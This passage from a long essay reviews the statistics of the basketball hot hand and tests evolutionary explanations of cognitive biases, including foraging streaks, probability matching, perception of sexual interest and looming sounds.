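The average share over the six sequences that have one is 2.5 ÷ 6, or 5/12, about 42%. Yet the flips are independent, and four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The two figures differ because heads that follow heads bunch together in a few sequences. HHH contributes two heads but counts only once in the average, the same as THT, which contributes a single tail. Calculating a share for each sequence and then averaging the shares therefore gives less than one half.

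Miller and Sanjurjo point out that one could use this to cheat people. For example, one could sell a $5 ticket for a game of four coin flips, which pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If the share is exactly half, or no flip follows a head, the game starts again. The ticket looks fair but is worth only $4 on average.

The same thing happens with a player who takes *n* shots and makes *m* of them. If the shots are independent, the expected share of makes among the shots that follow a make is

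(*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

because each make that starts a count is no longer available to follow one. For 50 makes in 100 shots this is 49/99, a shade under half. Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*, reached an explicit formula for this single-shot case by another route. The shortfall is larger for longer streaks. After five makes in a row, the expected share for a player who takes 100 shots and has an even chance on each is 35%, although the true chance is still 50%.

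Gilovich and his co-authors compared players' hit rates after three makes with their hit rates after three misses. Selecting shots this way from a finite sequence biases the first rate downward and the second upward. A player with no hot hand should therefore have shown a gap of about −8 percentage points in their experiment, rather than the zero they assumed.

### What the corrected data show

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the gap player by player, the average rose from 3 percentage points to 13. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points better than the median one. Of the 25 players who had made three shots in a row at least once, 19 shot better after makes than after misses. A test that avoids the mistake by shuffling each player's shots thousands of times gave a similar result. Miller and Sanjurjo also corrected the other shooting studies.

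| Data | Players | Shots per player | Corrected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic players | not stated | 40 | +18 |
| Cornell players | 25 | mostly 100 | +13 |
| NBA three-point contests | 33 | at least 100 | +8 |
| Experiment from 1979 | 6 | 540 | +7 |
| Experiment from 2014 | 8 | over 900 | +4 |

The gaps are all in the same direction, but they shrink as the number of shots per player grows. A player's shooting rate after three makes in a row is very noisy when it is based on only a few shots, so the lower estimates deserve more trust.

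In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) accept the correction but doubt how much the experiments can reveal. After allowing for the number of players tested, they could consistently reject pure chance for only one of the 26 Cornell players, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. They consider the evidence in that experiment confined to this player. Without the player with the largest corrected gap (56 points), the average gap is still about 11 points, so the estimate doesn't depend on one person, though how confident we can be in it may depend on a single player.

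They also show that the experiments were too small. By their formula, a test of 100 shots has only about a 25% chance of detecting a player who makes 55% of his shots after a make and 45% after a miss. An 80% chance would require about 620 shots. So even without the statistical error, the 1985 experiment could easily have missed a real hot hand.

Results from actual games are mixed. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) describes a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes in which making one free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, found streaks in five seasons of NBA free throws but suspected that players have better and worse periods, so one success need not cause another. Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *Hot Shots*, also found a small hot hand in free throws. In open play, they found that making one shot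 did not change a player's chance of making the next, and a longer run of makes reduced it. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found that some players have streaks during games, but the average player does worse than expected after consecutive makes.

One reason for the difference may be that after making a few shots, players take more difficult ones and opponents guard them more closely. But Lantis and Nesson found that the effect was limited even in the three-point contest, where nobody defends. Players shoot from five places around the line, and NBER's *Exploring the 'Hot Hand' in Basketball* reports that in 9,160 shots the effect appeared only when consecutive shots came from the same place. Three makes in a row did not improve a player's chance of making the next shot from a different place.

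So a hot hand probably exists when conditions barely change, but people may still exaggerate it. The fans in the 1985 study estimated a 19-point difference after a single shot. In the corrected Cornell data, the difference was 5.4 points even after two makes or two misses. Ritzwoller and Romano warn that such comparisons are loose, because the surveys and the experiments measured different things. Other evidence suggests people can sometimes recognise a hot player. Miller and Sanjurjo report that the Cornell players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher when bettors had predicted a make. In another experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much their shooting improved after three makes. They had not seen their teammates shoot in the experiment, but their rankings matched the results well.

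### When a streak is a clue to something else

Expecting a streak to continue can be sensible even if every shot is independent. Burns (2004), in *Heuristics as beliefs and as behaviors*, made this argument about choosing who takes the next shot. Suppose a coach has two new players, one who makes 60% of shots and one who makes 40%, and does not know which is which. One of them makes three in a row. The odds that this is the better player are (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. The chance that the player makes the next shot is then about 55%, up from 50% before the streak. The coach is therefore right to give this player the ball, even if the reason is a mistaken belief that making shots improves a player's chance on the next one.

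The benefit disappears as the coach gets to know the players. Three makes add almost no information about the ability of a player with a record of 5,000 shots. This case for relying on streaks therefore also depends on scarce data, and it is weakest for professional coaches, who have the most.

### Food in clumps

The anthropologist Clark Barrett and the psychologist Andreas Wilke trace the expectation of streaks to the search for food. Fruit, game and water tend to come in clumps, so finding one item is a sign that others are near. Wilke also told *The New York Times* (Zimmer 2014) that an unsuccessful search is a reason to move on. Haselton and colleagues classify the expectation as a heuristic adapted to clumped resources.

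The argument is strongest when finds and failures are equally common. Let *r* be the probability that the next result is the same as the last one, so a forager who always predicts a repeat is right with probability *r*. In a random sequence *r* is one half, and believing in streaks does no harm because any other way of guessing is also right half the time. In a clumped environment *r* might be 0.7, and the forager does well. In a dispersed environment, where finds are spaced out, *r* might be 0.4, so the forager is right 40% of the time, while always predicting a switch would be right 60% of the time.

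With these invented figures, always expecting streaks beats random guessing if more than a third of the forager's environments are clumped and the rest are dispersed. It never beats learning which kind of environment one is in. The foraging explanation therefore gives a reason to start by expecting streaks, but no reason to keep expecting them once there is enough evidence against them.

### Students, Shuar villagers and monkeys

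In 2009 Wilke and Barrett compared 32 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 32 Shuar people from a village in the Amazon who hunt, forage and grow crops. According to Science News' *In the Zone*, they played a computer game in which they searched for fruit trees, or for modern things such as parking spaces, over 100 trials, deciding on each whether to stay where they were or move. The computer placed the resources at random, but both groups acted as though the resources came in streaks.

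The bias appeared for every kind of resource, and the Society for Personality and Social Psychology notes that it was larger for natural events than for artificial ones. It was weakest when American students predicted coin tosses. Wilke and Barrett took this to mean that people expect streaks by default and that experience with truly random devices reduces the expectation but does not remove it.

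The comparison makes it unlikely that basketball, casinos or modern schooling created the belief in streaks. The belief could still be learned rather than innate, because Shuar foragers and Californian drivers both have a lifetime of experience with things that cluster. The weaker bias for coins suggests that people learn at least part of what they expect. The game also gave players little reason to change their minds, since a player loses nothing by expecting streaks when the chances are even.

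In *Hot-hand bias in rhesus monkeys*, Blanchard, Wilke and Hayden (2014) had three monkeys choose left or right by moving their eyes, and rewarded correct choices. The correct side tended to repeat in one kind of game, tended to alternate in another, and was random in a third. The monkeys played for weeks and completed an average of 1,244 trials per condition, according to NDTV's *Monkeys believe in winning streaks*. They learned both patterns but did better when the correct side tended to repeat. The University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, reported that the monkeys kept choosing as if they expected streaks when the rewards were random.

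Monkeys don't learn about streaks from basketball or stories about luck, so the result supports the view that the bias is older than human culture. But the sample was only three animals, and there is a simpler explanation. Animals tend to repeat whatever has just earned them a reward, and a monkey that does this will master a repeating sequence faster than an alternating one without expecting anything about the sequence. This tendency may itself be an adaptation to clumped food. If so, the evolutionary argument could still be right, but the result would not show that monkeys believe in streaks.

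People's expectations also depend on the situation. Wilke, Minich and colleagues (*A Game of Hide and Seek*, 2015) had participants hide and search for items in collaborative and competitive settings. Competitors have reason to scatter the items they hide from each other. In the competitive setting, searchers moved equally far whether or not they had just found something, which suits scattered items. In the collaborative setting, they searched as if items came in clumps. This is good evidence that the expectation is flexible rather than fixed.

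People did badly when streaks were absent and noticing this would have helped them win. In *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, Scheibehenne, Todd and Wilke let people choose which sequences to predict. Most preferred a purely random sequence to one that alternated moderately often, giving up the chance to win more than half of their bets. Extensive feedback did not correct this. Most seemed to stay with a choice that had won and switch after one that had lost, a strategy that suits streaks but works poorly when outcomes alternate. Science News reports that their losing bets on alternating sequences became more frequent over 250 trials.

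### The opposite mistake

The clumping account does not easily explain the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several heads a tail is due. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, prefer an explanation that covers both mistakes. They build on the economist Matthew Rabin's version of Tversky and Kahneman's "law of small numbers", the mistaken belief that even a small sample should closely resemble the population it comes from.

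In Rabin's account, someone who believes in the law of small numbers treats flips of a fair coin as draws without replacement from an urn with, say, four heads and four tails. After three heads, only one head remains among the five balls, so a tail seems due, which is the gambler's fallacy. The same person might watch a basketball player who could be average, with four makes in an urn of eight, or hot, with six. Three makes in a row have a probability of about 7% from the average urn and 36% from the hot one, so the streak seems five times as likely from a hot player. If the shots were independent, with chances of 50% and 75%, it would be only about 3.4 times as likely. The same belief therefore makes a person expect a streak to reverse when the odds are known and read too much into it when they are not.

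This account fits what people do with coins and players better than a general expectation of clumps does. It doesn't explain the monkeys' behavior as well, unless monkeys also have beliefs about small samples. Both accounts could be true, because foraging might explain why people are ready to treat a streak as meaningful at all.

People might even learn the gambler's fallacy from experience. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that people who watch many short sequences of coin flips, and forget how many flips each contributed, would conclude that heads follow heads less than half the time, for the same reason as in the coin table.

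### Guessing in proportion

People also look for patterns when they should bet on the more likely result. Suppose a light turns red or green at random, with red coming up 70% of the time. Someone who always guesses red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70% of trials and green on the rest, which is called probability matching. They are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

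Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler (2008) proposed in *The smart potential behind probability matching* that people who match probabilities are looking for a pattern. Someone who hopes to predict every light correctly cannot guess red each time. In their experiment, the sequence was random at first and later contained a real pattern. People who had matched during the random part were more likely to find the pattern.

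Whether searching for patterns is worthwhile depends on how often they exist. With the red and green lights, a matcher loses 12 correct guesses in every 100 while the lights are random. If a perfect pattern appears and only the matcher finds it, the matcher gains 30 in every 100. Matching produces more correct guesses overall if patterns are present more than about 29% of the time, and the threshold is higher if they take a long time to find.

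But people can look for a pattern without matching their guesses to how often each colour appears. The guess doesn't affect which light comes on, so a person could always guess red, the more common colour, and watch for a pattern without losing anything. Matching helps only when a person has to try an option to learn about it, as a forager must visit a bush to find out whether it has berries. Gaissmaier and Schooler found that people who match are often those who look for patterns, but matching may be a careless by-product of that search.

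### Small samples and strong impressions

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that a limited memory helps people notice relationships. People can hold only about seven items in mind, so they judge whether two things go together from a few recent cases. If the two things are truly related, a small sample will more often than not make the relationship look stronger than it is. In an experiment published in 1997, Kareev and two colleagues found evidence that people with a smaller memory span perceive relationships as stronger. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, cite Kareev's argument as a case in which overestimating correlations can be adaptive, because it helps people detect associations early.

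Small samples have a real but small advantage in detecting correlations. If two normally distributed quantities have a true correlation of 0.5, about 54% of samples of seven will show a stronger one, against 52% of samples of 30. But small samples also produce many more false positives. When two quantities are unrelated, about a quarter of samples of seven show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, while only about one in 200 samples of 30 does. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson argued in 2005 that the advantage of small samples disappears once one counts these false positives. A person who must act before seeing 30 cases might still accept them if missing a real relationship were much worse than imagining one, but the reason would then be the unequal harm of the two errors and would have little to do with memory limits.

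Brody and colleagues study what evidence people should look for once they suspect something. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In their model, a person must choose between two hypotheses and can consult sources that lean towards one or the other. The source that minimises the risk of a wrong choice leans towards the hypothesis the person already favours, and leans further the surer the person is. In their example, an initially undecided person who follows this strategy has a 31% risk of error after one consultation, 24% after two and 19% after three, compared with 23% for someone who asks a neutral source three times and follows the majority. A person using the biased strategy also needs to remember only how many answers there have been and what the latest one was.

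The model uses the mathematics of quantum probability, which allows for observations that have no joint probability distribution. Nobody has shown that newspapers or the results of basketball shots behave like that. The model also concerns which source to consult, and assumes that the person then updates correctly on what it reports, so it does not justify fans remembering every streak and forgetting the misses that ended them.

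### Skinner's pigeons

B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment seemed to show that animals see causes where there are only coincidences. He put eight hungry pigeons in cages and gave them food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six developed distinct habits, such as turning anticlockwise or tossing their heads. Skinner thought each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food came, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when food came again. He wrote that the birds behaved as if their movements produced the food.

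In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded the birds' behaviour through the whole interval. The birds turned and wandered mostly after food, when the next delivery was some way off. As it approached, nearly all of them pecked. Some birds had at first kept their heads in the food hopper when the food arrived. By Skinner's reasoning they should have gone on doing so, but pecking replaced this behaviour. In 1985 William Timberlake and Gary Lucas also found that the birds behaved much alike, and explained this as the normal behaviour of pigeons expecting food. On this reading, the pigeons had correctly learned when food would come.

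*Evolutionary Reasons For Believing In Luck* (Mills, 2011) describes further evidence that Skinner underestimated his pigeons. The psychologist Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell if an event resulted from their own action or from chance, and they did as well as people given the same task. If Skinner did underestimate them, the most famous example of animal superstition offers little support for the view that superstition is a fault of the mind, or for the view that it is a useful by-product of learning.

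The theoretical case for superstition doesn't depend on the pigeon experiments. Foster and Kokko's model treats superstition as a response to an uncertain sign that is worthwhile on average. Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt extended the idea to animals that can learn and that choose repeatedly between a familiar action and an unfamiliar one. In their model, an animal drops a harmful superstition but may indefinitely keep one that does little harm, because it would have to stop the ritual to discover that the ritual does nothing. This prediction is plausible for lucky charms. It also implies that superstitions should be rare where feedback is plentiful and mistakes are serious.

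### Patterns and the feeling of control

Killeen told Mills that knocking on wood restores a semblance of control, which feels good. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky had reported a similar effect in their 2008 paper *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*. They made some participants feel powerless, for example by having them recall a situation in which they had no control. These participants were more likely to see objects in pictures of pure visual noise and to suspect conspiracies in ambiguous stories. The result fits the adaptive view, since someone who has lost control of events has good reason to search harder for their causes.

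The claim that lowering people's sense of control makes them see more illusory patterns has not held up well. *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception*, published by Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder in 2018, reported a series of experiments that used several methods to lower people's sense of control and found no reliable effect. People who feel powerless in their daily lives may still differ from others in the patterns they see. But there is now little reason to think that spending a few minutes remembering a time of helplessness changes how people perceive patterns, which was the effect the adaptive explanation was meant to explain.

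### Gamblers and investors

Believing in streaks makes a roulette player lose more only if it leads them to bet more often or in larger amounts. On a wheel with a single zero, a bet on red loses 2.7% of the stake on average, whatever the last ten spins were. There is evidence that the belief does lead people to bet more. Jonathan Guryan and Melissa Kearney (2008) found in *Gambling at Lucky Stores* that shops which had sold a winning jackpot ticket sold 12 to 38% more lottery tickets in the following week, relative to other shops, although the tickets return much less than their price on average.

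Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues (2015), in *Illusionary pattern detection in habitual gamblers*, proposed that people who inherit a stronger tendency to see streaks are more drawn to gambling. Gaissmaier, Wilke and others later found that habitual gamblers matched probabilities more than similar people who did not gamble. The gamblers also did worse on a test of whether people check their first answer, which could explain the extra matching. Impulsiveness may therefore matter more than a stronger tendency to see patterns. Because the researchers compared existing groups, years of gambling could also have shaped how the gamblers made choices.

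Investors who follow past success can lose too. In *Dumb Money* (2008), Andrea Frazzini and Owen Lamont tracked the money American savers moved between mutual funds. The shares held by the funds savers favoured went on to do worse than others, so switching funds reduced savers' wealth in the long run. Some of this may reflect a mistaken belief in a fund manager's hot hand, though other motives could explain the same data. Some streaks in markets are real, since shares that have done well for several months have tended to keep doing well for a while. But savers typically kept buying too late, after the gains had passed.

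## Tests of whether biases evolved to avoid costly errors

Los Angeles students, Shuar villagers and rhesus monkeys all seem to expect streaks, but shared experience could explain much of this. The same problem affects every claim that natural selection produced a bias to avoid harmful errors. People who lean towards the less harmful error may have inherited a distorted judgment or learned one, or they may judge accurately and act cautiously because they have weighed the consequences.

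### What would distinguish an evolved bias

Correctly predicting a bias before anyone has looked for it supports an evolutionary explanation more strongly than explaining a known bias does, provided that rival explanations predict something different. If the bias appears in many cultures and in related species, customs and language are unlikely causes, and if it appears early in childhood, there has been less time to learn it. Shared experience could still explain a bias in judging approaching sounds, because things get louder as they approach in every culture, and for monkeys as well.

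Changing the payoffs is the best way to distinguish a bias from an accurate weighing of costs. Someone who weighs costs should stop favoring one error when both become equally harmful, while an inherited distortion should persist. But evolved tendencies can also be flexible. In *Is a Non-evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) argue that individuals who behaved the same way in all surroundings would have left few descendants, so evolved minds should respond to context in systematic ways. Researchers therefore have to specify beforehand which changes should affect a bias and which should not.

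### Men's judgments of women's interest

In 1982 the psychologist Antonia Abbey had pairs of strangers, each a man and a woman, talk briefly while another man and woman watched through one-way glass. The men rated the women's sexual interest higher than the women did. Later researchers found a similar gap with photographs, videos and written scenes.

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that men overestimate women's sexual interest because underestimating it was the worse mistake for ancestral men. A man who wrongly thought a woman was interested wasted some time and effort, while one who wrongly thought she was not lost a chance to have children. This bias was already known, but Haselton and Buss also made two new predictions. The first was that women would underestimate men's interest in commitment, because an ancestral woman whose partner left her with a child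 lost more than one who kept a sincere man waiting. The second was that men would not overestimate the sexual interest of their own sisters.

In their second study, 168 female and 121 male undergraduates rated statements and situations on a scale from −3 to +3. One question was how likely a woman is to want sex with a man if she smiles at him repeatedly during a party. The average ratings were as follows.

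| What participants rated | Rated by the other sex | Rated by the same sex | Rated by people about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's sexual interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Men's interest in commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Women's interest in commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

Interest can't be observed directly, so Haselton and Buss had to infer it from ratings. They reasoned that women might understate their own sexual interest to protect their reputations and overstate that of rivals, so the truth would lie between the two ratings. They therefore counted an error only when the other sex's rating fell outside that range. By this standard, men overestimated women's sexual interest and women underestimated men's interest in commitment, as predicted. Men's ratings of women's interest in commitment and women's ratings of men's sexual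 interest could have been accurate.

Most of the gap, however, is between how people rated themselves and how they rated others of their own sex. Men rated women's sexual interest 1.81 points higher than women rated their own, but women also rated other women's interest 1.35 points higher than their own. Women rated men's interest in commitment 1.82 points lower than men rated their own, and men rated other men's interest 1.54 points lower than their own. Both sexes rated others of their own sex as more interested in sex, and less interested in commitment, than themselves.

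The prediction about sisters was correct, but women's ratings of brothers were also lower. Men rated a sister's sexual interest at −1.03, against 0.02 for other women. Women rated a brother's at −0.50, against 1.37 for other men, a larger drop. Haselton and Buss had made no prediction about brothers, and under their theory women have no overestimate that could disappear when the man is a brother. Perhaps people just dislike thinking of a sibling as sexual.

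### Whether women understate their interest

Perilloux and Kurzban (2015), in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?*, asked whether the women's answers, rather than the men's, might be inaccurate. According to Penn Today, they first had 271 men and 213 women rate 15 dating behaviours, such as holding hands, and found the usual gap, with men's ratings higher than women's. They then asked new participants to guess how those women had answered. Men gave much the same ratings as before, even with an incentive to be truthful, while women's ratings rose towards the men's. In a further study, both sexes thought that women wanted sex more than women would say.

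Perilloux and Kurzban concluded that men might judge accurately what women want and avoid costly errors through their behavior, a possibility McKay and Efferson had raised against error management theory. Perilloux and Kurzban's data leave room for doubt. In the guessing study, men's guesses were too high compared with what the women had written. Women also guessed too high, so the mistake is not limited to men. Men and women agreed about what other women really want, but both could be wrong if they share a stereotype.

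Damian Murray and colleagues worried that people who answer two similar questions in a row feel they should answer them differently. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Sexual Adaptation and Miscommunication in the Age of #MeToo*, they asked 414 American women what they would say about their sexual intentions and what they would actually want, varying the order of the questions. The order changed the answers, and Murray and colleagues maintained that men do overestimate women's sexual intentions.

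Isabelle Engeler and Priya Raghubir tried to estimate how much of the gap between men's and women's ratings of women's sexual intentions comes from men overestimating and how much from women understating. *Men and women interpret the sexual intent behind dating behaviours very differently* (Fradera, 2017) reports that women rated their own intentions 23% below men's estimates when they answered about themselves first, but only 8% below when they answered about other people first. The researchers' best guess was that women's understatement accounts for about half of the gap and men's overestimation for the rest, which seems a fair reading of the American evidence as a whole.

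### Seeing one's own interest in others

Speed-dating experiments use real dates instead of imagined ones, and the partner reports their own interest. Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019), in *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, studied 586 men and 640 women in 3,850 three-minute conversations. After each conversation, both people rated their own sexual interest and their partner's apparent interest from 1 to 7.

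After the researchers controlled for the partner's stated interest, men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did. This difference fell to 0.03 points when they also controlled for the raters' own interest, openness to uncommitted sex and self-rated attractiveness. An increase of one standard deviation in a rater's own interest was associated with 0.54 points more perceived interest, compared with only 0.08 points for the same increase in the partner's actual interest.

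Men may therefore perceive more interest than women do mainly because they feel more interest themselves and both sexes assume that others feel as they do. Selection could have shaped men's greater interest, or the habit of projecting it, but neither is a special bias in how men read women. Projection might also explain why ratings fell for brothers as well as sisters, since people have no interest in a sibling to project. Lee and colleagues caution that their data do not establish what causes what.

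A smaller Dutch experiment gives the original theory some support. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, followed 67 people through 277 speed dates. Men who wanted another date overestimated their partner's interest more often than women who wanted one, while uninterested men and women did not differ. Men may therefore project their own interest more strongly, although the difference was not robust in one of the two analyses.

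### Other countries and other ages

Perilloux, Muñoz-Reyes and colleagues (2015), in *Do (non-American) Men Overestimate Women's Sexual Intentions?*, gave the list of dating behaviours to 372 people in Spain, Chile and France. Men's ratings exceeded women's by 0.66 standard deviations in Spain, the same as in the American data, and by 0.50 in both Chile and France. Part of the gap came from one item, buying a partner expensive jewellery, which women in these countries rarely do early in a relationship. Without it, the gap was 0.56 in Spain and 0.38 in Chile, and only the Spanish gap was still statistically significant. The paper gives 0.12 for France, but its test statistic implies about 0.4.

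This is weak evidence against a universal bias, because a study with 93 French participants would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about a third of the time. The differences between countries are more informative. Men gave similar answers in every country, while American women gave lower ratings than every other group except Chilean women, so the size of men's apparent bias depends largely on how candid women are in each country.

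Obrecht and Agrillo (2026) report in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* that men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest has also appeared in Norway and Japan. But the average participant across 83 studies was 22.9 years old, and the two knew of no attempt to repeat the basic finding in people over 40. They note that error management theory could predict either a weaker bias as men's fertility declines or an equally strong one if false alarms still do little harm. The pattern can also reverse in established couples. Dobson found in *Perceptions of Sexual Advances* that women overestimated their partner's advances, while men underestimated them or showed no bias.

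By the criteria above, this case is modest. Error management theory predicted women's scepticism about commitment before anyone had reported it. Men's estimates did not change when they had an incentive to be truthful, but accurate estimates would not have changed either. No one could expect this bias to appear early in childhood. Men probably overestimate women's interest somewhat, but there is little sign that they have a specialised mechanism for doing so.

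### Approaching sounds

Haselton and colleagues also count the way people hear approaching sounds as an effect of error management. In one experiment in *Behavioural bias for looming sounds*, listeners wearing headphones heard a tone get louder or quieter by 5 decibels. They judged both the change in loudness and the apparent movement to be greater when the tone got louder. *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds* (Neuhoff, 2016) reports two studies in which listeners also judged approaching sounds to be moving faster. Neuhoff proposes that hearing works as a warning system, and that expecting an object too early gives the listener more time to get out of the way.

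These errors may be connected through the physics of sound. When a source making a steady sound approaches at constant speed in the open, the time to arrival in seconds is about 8.7 divided by the rate at which its sound is rising, in decibels per second. A car 40 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second will arrive in 4 seconds, and its sound is rising by about 2.2 decibels per second. A listener who heard that rise as 2.7 would expect the car in 3.2 seconds, so exaggerating the change would be enough to produce the margin of safety.

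Evidence from other species is much better for looming sounds than for sexual interest. *Auditory looming perception in rhesus monkeys* (2002) reports that macaques, like people, responded more to sounds that grew louder than to sounds that grew quieter, but only for tones and not for broadband noise, a hiss-like mix of many frequencies. A tone reliably indicates a single source, so this limit makes sense if the tendency exists to detect approaching objects. In *Multisensory integration of looming signals by rhesus monkeys*, macaques preferred to look at an approaching object while hearing an approaching sound, but had no such preference for matching sights and sounds that receded.

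Rats show a related effect. A faint sound just before a loud noise makes them startle less. *Looming Effects on Attentional Modulation of Prepulse Inhibition Paradigm* reports that a faint sound lasting 120 milliseconds reduced the startle more when it rose in loudness than when it fell. The rising sound's final loudness does not seem to explain this by itself, because a steady sound at that loudness had a different effect.

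These animal experiments measure attention and reactions, so they don't show that animals overestimate how close approaching objects are. A monkey that judged distance accurately would still benefit from attending to anything coming towards it. The evidence of overestimation comes from human listeners, who may have learned the bias over a lifetime of hearing things approach.

Newborns have had far less practice with sound than adults. *Cortical signatures of auditory looming bias show cue-specific adaptation* compared the brain responses of newborns and young adults to the same sounds, and found that the differences depend on which distance cue the sound carries. That would fit an inherited tendency that experience adjusts. But it is hard to know what a newborn's brain response implies about how loud or near the sound seems.

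Researchers still disagree about whether the bias has anything to do with danger. *Threat-related corticocortical connectivity elicited by rapid auditory looms* acknowledges that people might learn it from harmless experience, or that it might come from other features of the sounds. Its recordings point to frontal brain regions usually linked with threat and fear. This supports the safety account, but activity in a region is only indirect evidence of what the listener is doing. *No error on the side of safety*, a study from 2026, looked for representational momentum, the tendency to remember a moving thing's last position as further along its path than it was. It found none for approaching sounds, although people should have remembered them as closer if they erred towards safety in every judgement about approaching objects.

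The tendency to hear approaching sounds as arriving too early is well established in people, and something like it exists in other mammals, so it likely has an evolved basis. It is less certain that it evolved because early errors did less harm than late ones. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) includes approaching objects among the cases that error management theory explains, but it appeared four years after the macaque experiment, so it was explaining a known result. A more demanding test would pay listeners for naming the exact moment of arrival and fine them more for answering too early than too late. People who heard accurately but answered cautiously would then answer late, while people who misheard the approach would have trouble doing so.

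### Snakes, shocks and clean cups

In their 2003 chapter, Haselton and Buss describe research by Tomarken and colleagues, published in 1989, on how people link pictures with electric shocks. Participants overestimated how often shocks accompanied pictures of snakes or spiders, but not pictures of mushrooms, flowers or electrical outlets, even though outlets are dangerous and obviously connected with shock. Everyday experience should have produced a bias towards outlets, so the result is good evidence that something other than present danger directs the bias. Cultural stories about snakes could still contribute.

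The rest of the evidence on snakes mostly concerns speed. The University of Basel's *From just-so stories to evidence* cites findings that three-year-olds spot snakes faster than flowers or frogs, that eight-month-old infants show a similar readiness, and that some nerve cells in monkeys respond faster to pictures of snakes than to faces. It also reports that lemurs, which evolved on Madagascar without venomous snakes, see less well than primates that lived alongside such snakes. Lemurs differ from monkeys in many other ways, so the infant findings are better evidence. But error management theory predicts a tendency to see snakes that are not there, and spotting real snakes quickly does not show that tendency.

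Disgust is a clearer example of a response that ignores present risk. Haselton and Buss cite studies in which most three- and four-year-olds refused juice after an experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach into it. Adults would not drink from a urine-collection cup they had seen taken new from its box, and were reluctant to use sugar from a bottle marked "not sodium cyanide". The adults presumably knew that the cup was clean. If so, their beliefs were accurate and only their reluctance was out of proportion to the risk, like the response of a smoke alarm with a low trigger. Selection may well have produced that reluctance, but this doesn't support the idea that false beliefs can be adaptive.

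### Stories fitted after the fact

Critics call many evolutionary explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Almost any trait can be made to look useful by imagining a past in which it was. The University of Basel page distinguishes how a trait could have evolved from how it did. Showing how it did requires evidence about the ancestral environment, inherited variation in the trait, and selection acting on that variation. None of the cases above includes evidence of such selection. According to the page, a general readiness for false alarms is also probably a pattern that selection tends to produce in many separate systems, rather than a single adaptation, so each system needs its own evidence.

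Nettle and Scott-Phillips argue that evolutionary psychology can lead to discoveries. Researchers can work backwards from a known property of the mind to its function, but they can also start from a problem that ancestors faced and predict properties that nobody has yet observed. Critics object that we know little about extinct humans, and Nettle and Scott-Phillips reply that the necessary assumptions are uncontroversial, such as that there were males and females, threats and allies. That is true of much evolutionary psychology, but error management theory also requires an assumption about which of two errors was more harmful. Haselton and Buss supposed that a man whose advances failed lost little besides time. In a small group where everyone knew everyone, he might also have lost his reputation or angered the woman's relatives, and no one has figures for how large these risks were.

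The defence works for women's scepticism about commitment, which the theory predicted, but failed predictions should count too. In *Cross-sex and intrasexual theory of mind* (2026), Baca, Costello, Buss and colleagues tested new predictions on 710 adults. They expected men to exaggerate how much casual sex women want, and women to judge men more accurately. Men did overestimate how many partners women want and underestimate how long women wait before wanting sex, but they did not clearly overestimate women's comfort with sex without love. Women unexpectedly made similar mistakes about men, and both sexes also overestimated the desires of their own sex.

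Baca and colleagues suggest that people may exaggerate their rivals' desires to disparage them and to guard against infidelity. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. Nettle and Scott-Phillips concede that evolutionary psychology is closer to a framework for producing theories than to a theory. If so, a failed prediction counts against one hypothesis without refuting the framework, and for the same reason a successful prediction does little to confirm the framework.

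### When a bias outlives its usefulness

Mismatch is the idea that a tendency that helped people's ancestors may harm people now because conditions have changed. The idea is reasonable but easy to misuse. If researchers treat a helpful bias as an adaptation and a harmful one as an adaptation to past conditions, no result could count against the theory that biases are adaptations.

The model of costly errors makes the mismatch hypothesis testable. If missing a danger once did nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and the two errors now do equal harm, the best threshold for acting has risen from a 10% chance of danger to 50%. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people who still use the old threshold will go wrong only when the chance is between 10% and 50%, and only where the old costs no longer apply. It also predicts that the bias will vary little between places with different costs.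 If the bias does vary with the costs, people are adjusting to the present and mismatch is the wrong explanation. The test is meaningful only if the estimate of the old costs comes from evidence other than the bias itself.

The best-known example, the craving for sugar and fat, fails a check of this kind. The simple account assumes that selection never gave people a way to limit their appetite. Nettle and Scott-Phillips object that researchers have known for decades of mechanisms that regulate sugar intake, and that obesity in the West mainly affects the poor, especially poor women. People who can buy whatever they like are more often slim. A better evolutionary account would treat an unreliable food supply as a signal to eat more and store fat. It predicts that obesity should follow food insecurity more closely than food abundance.

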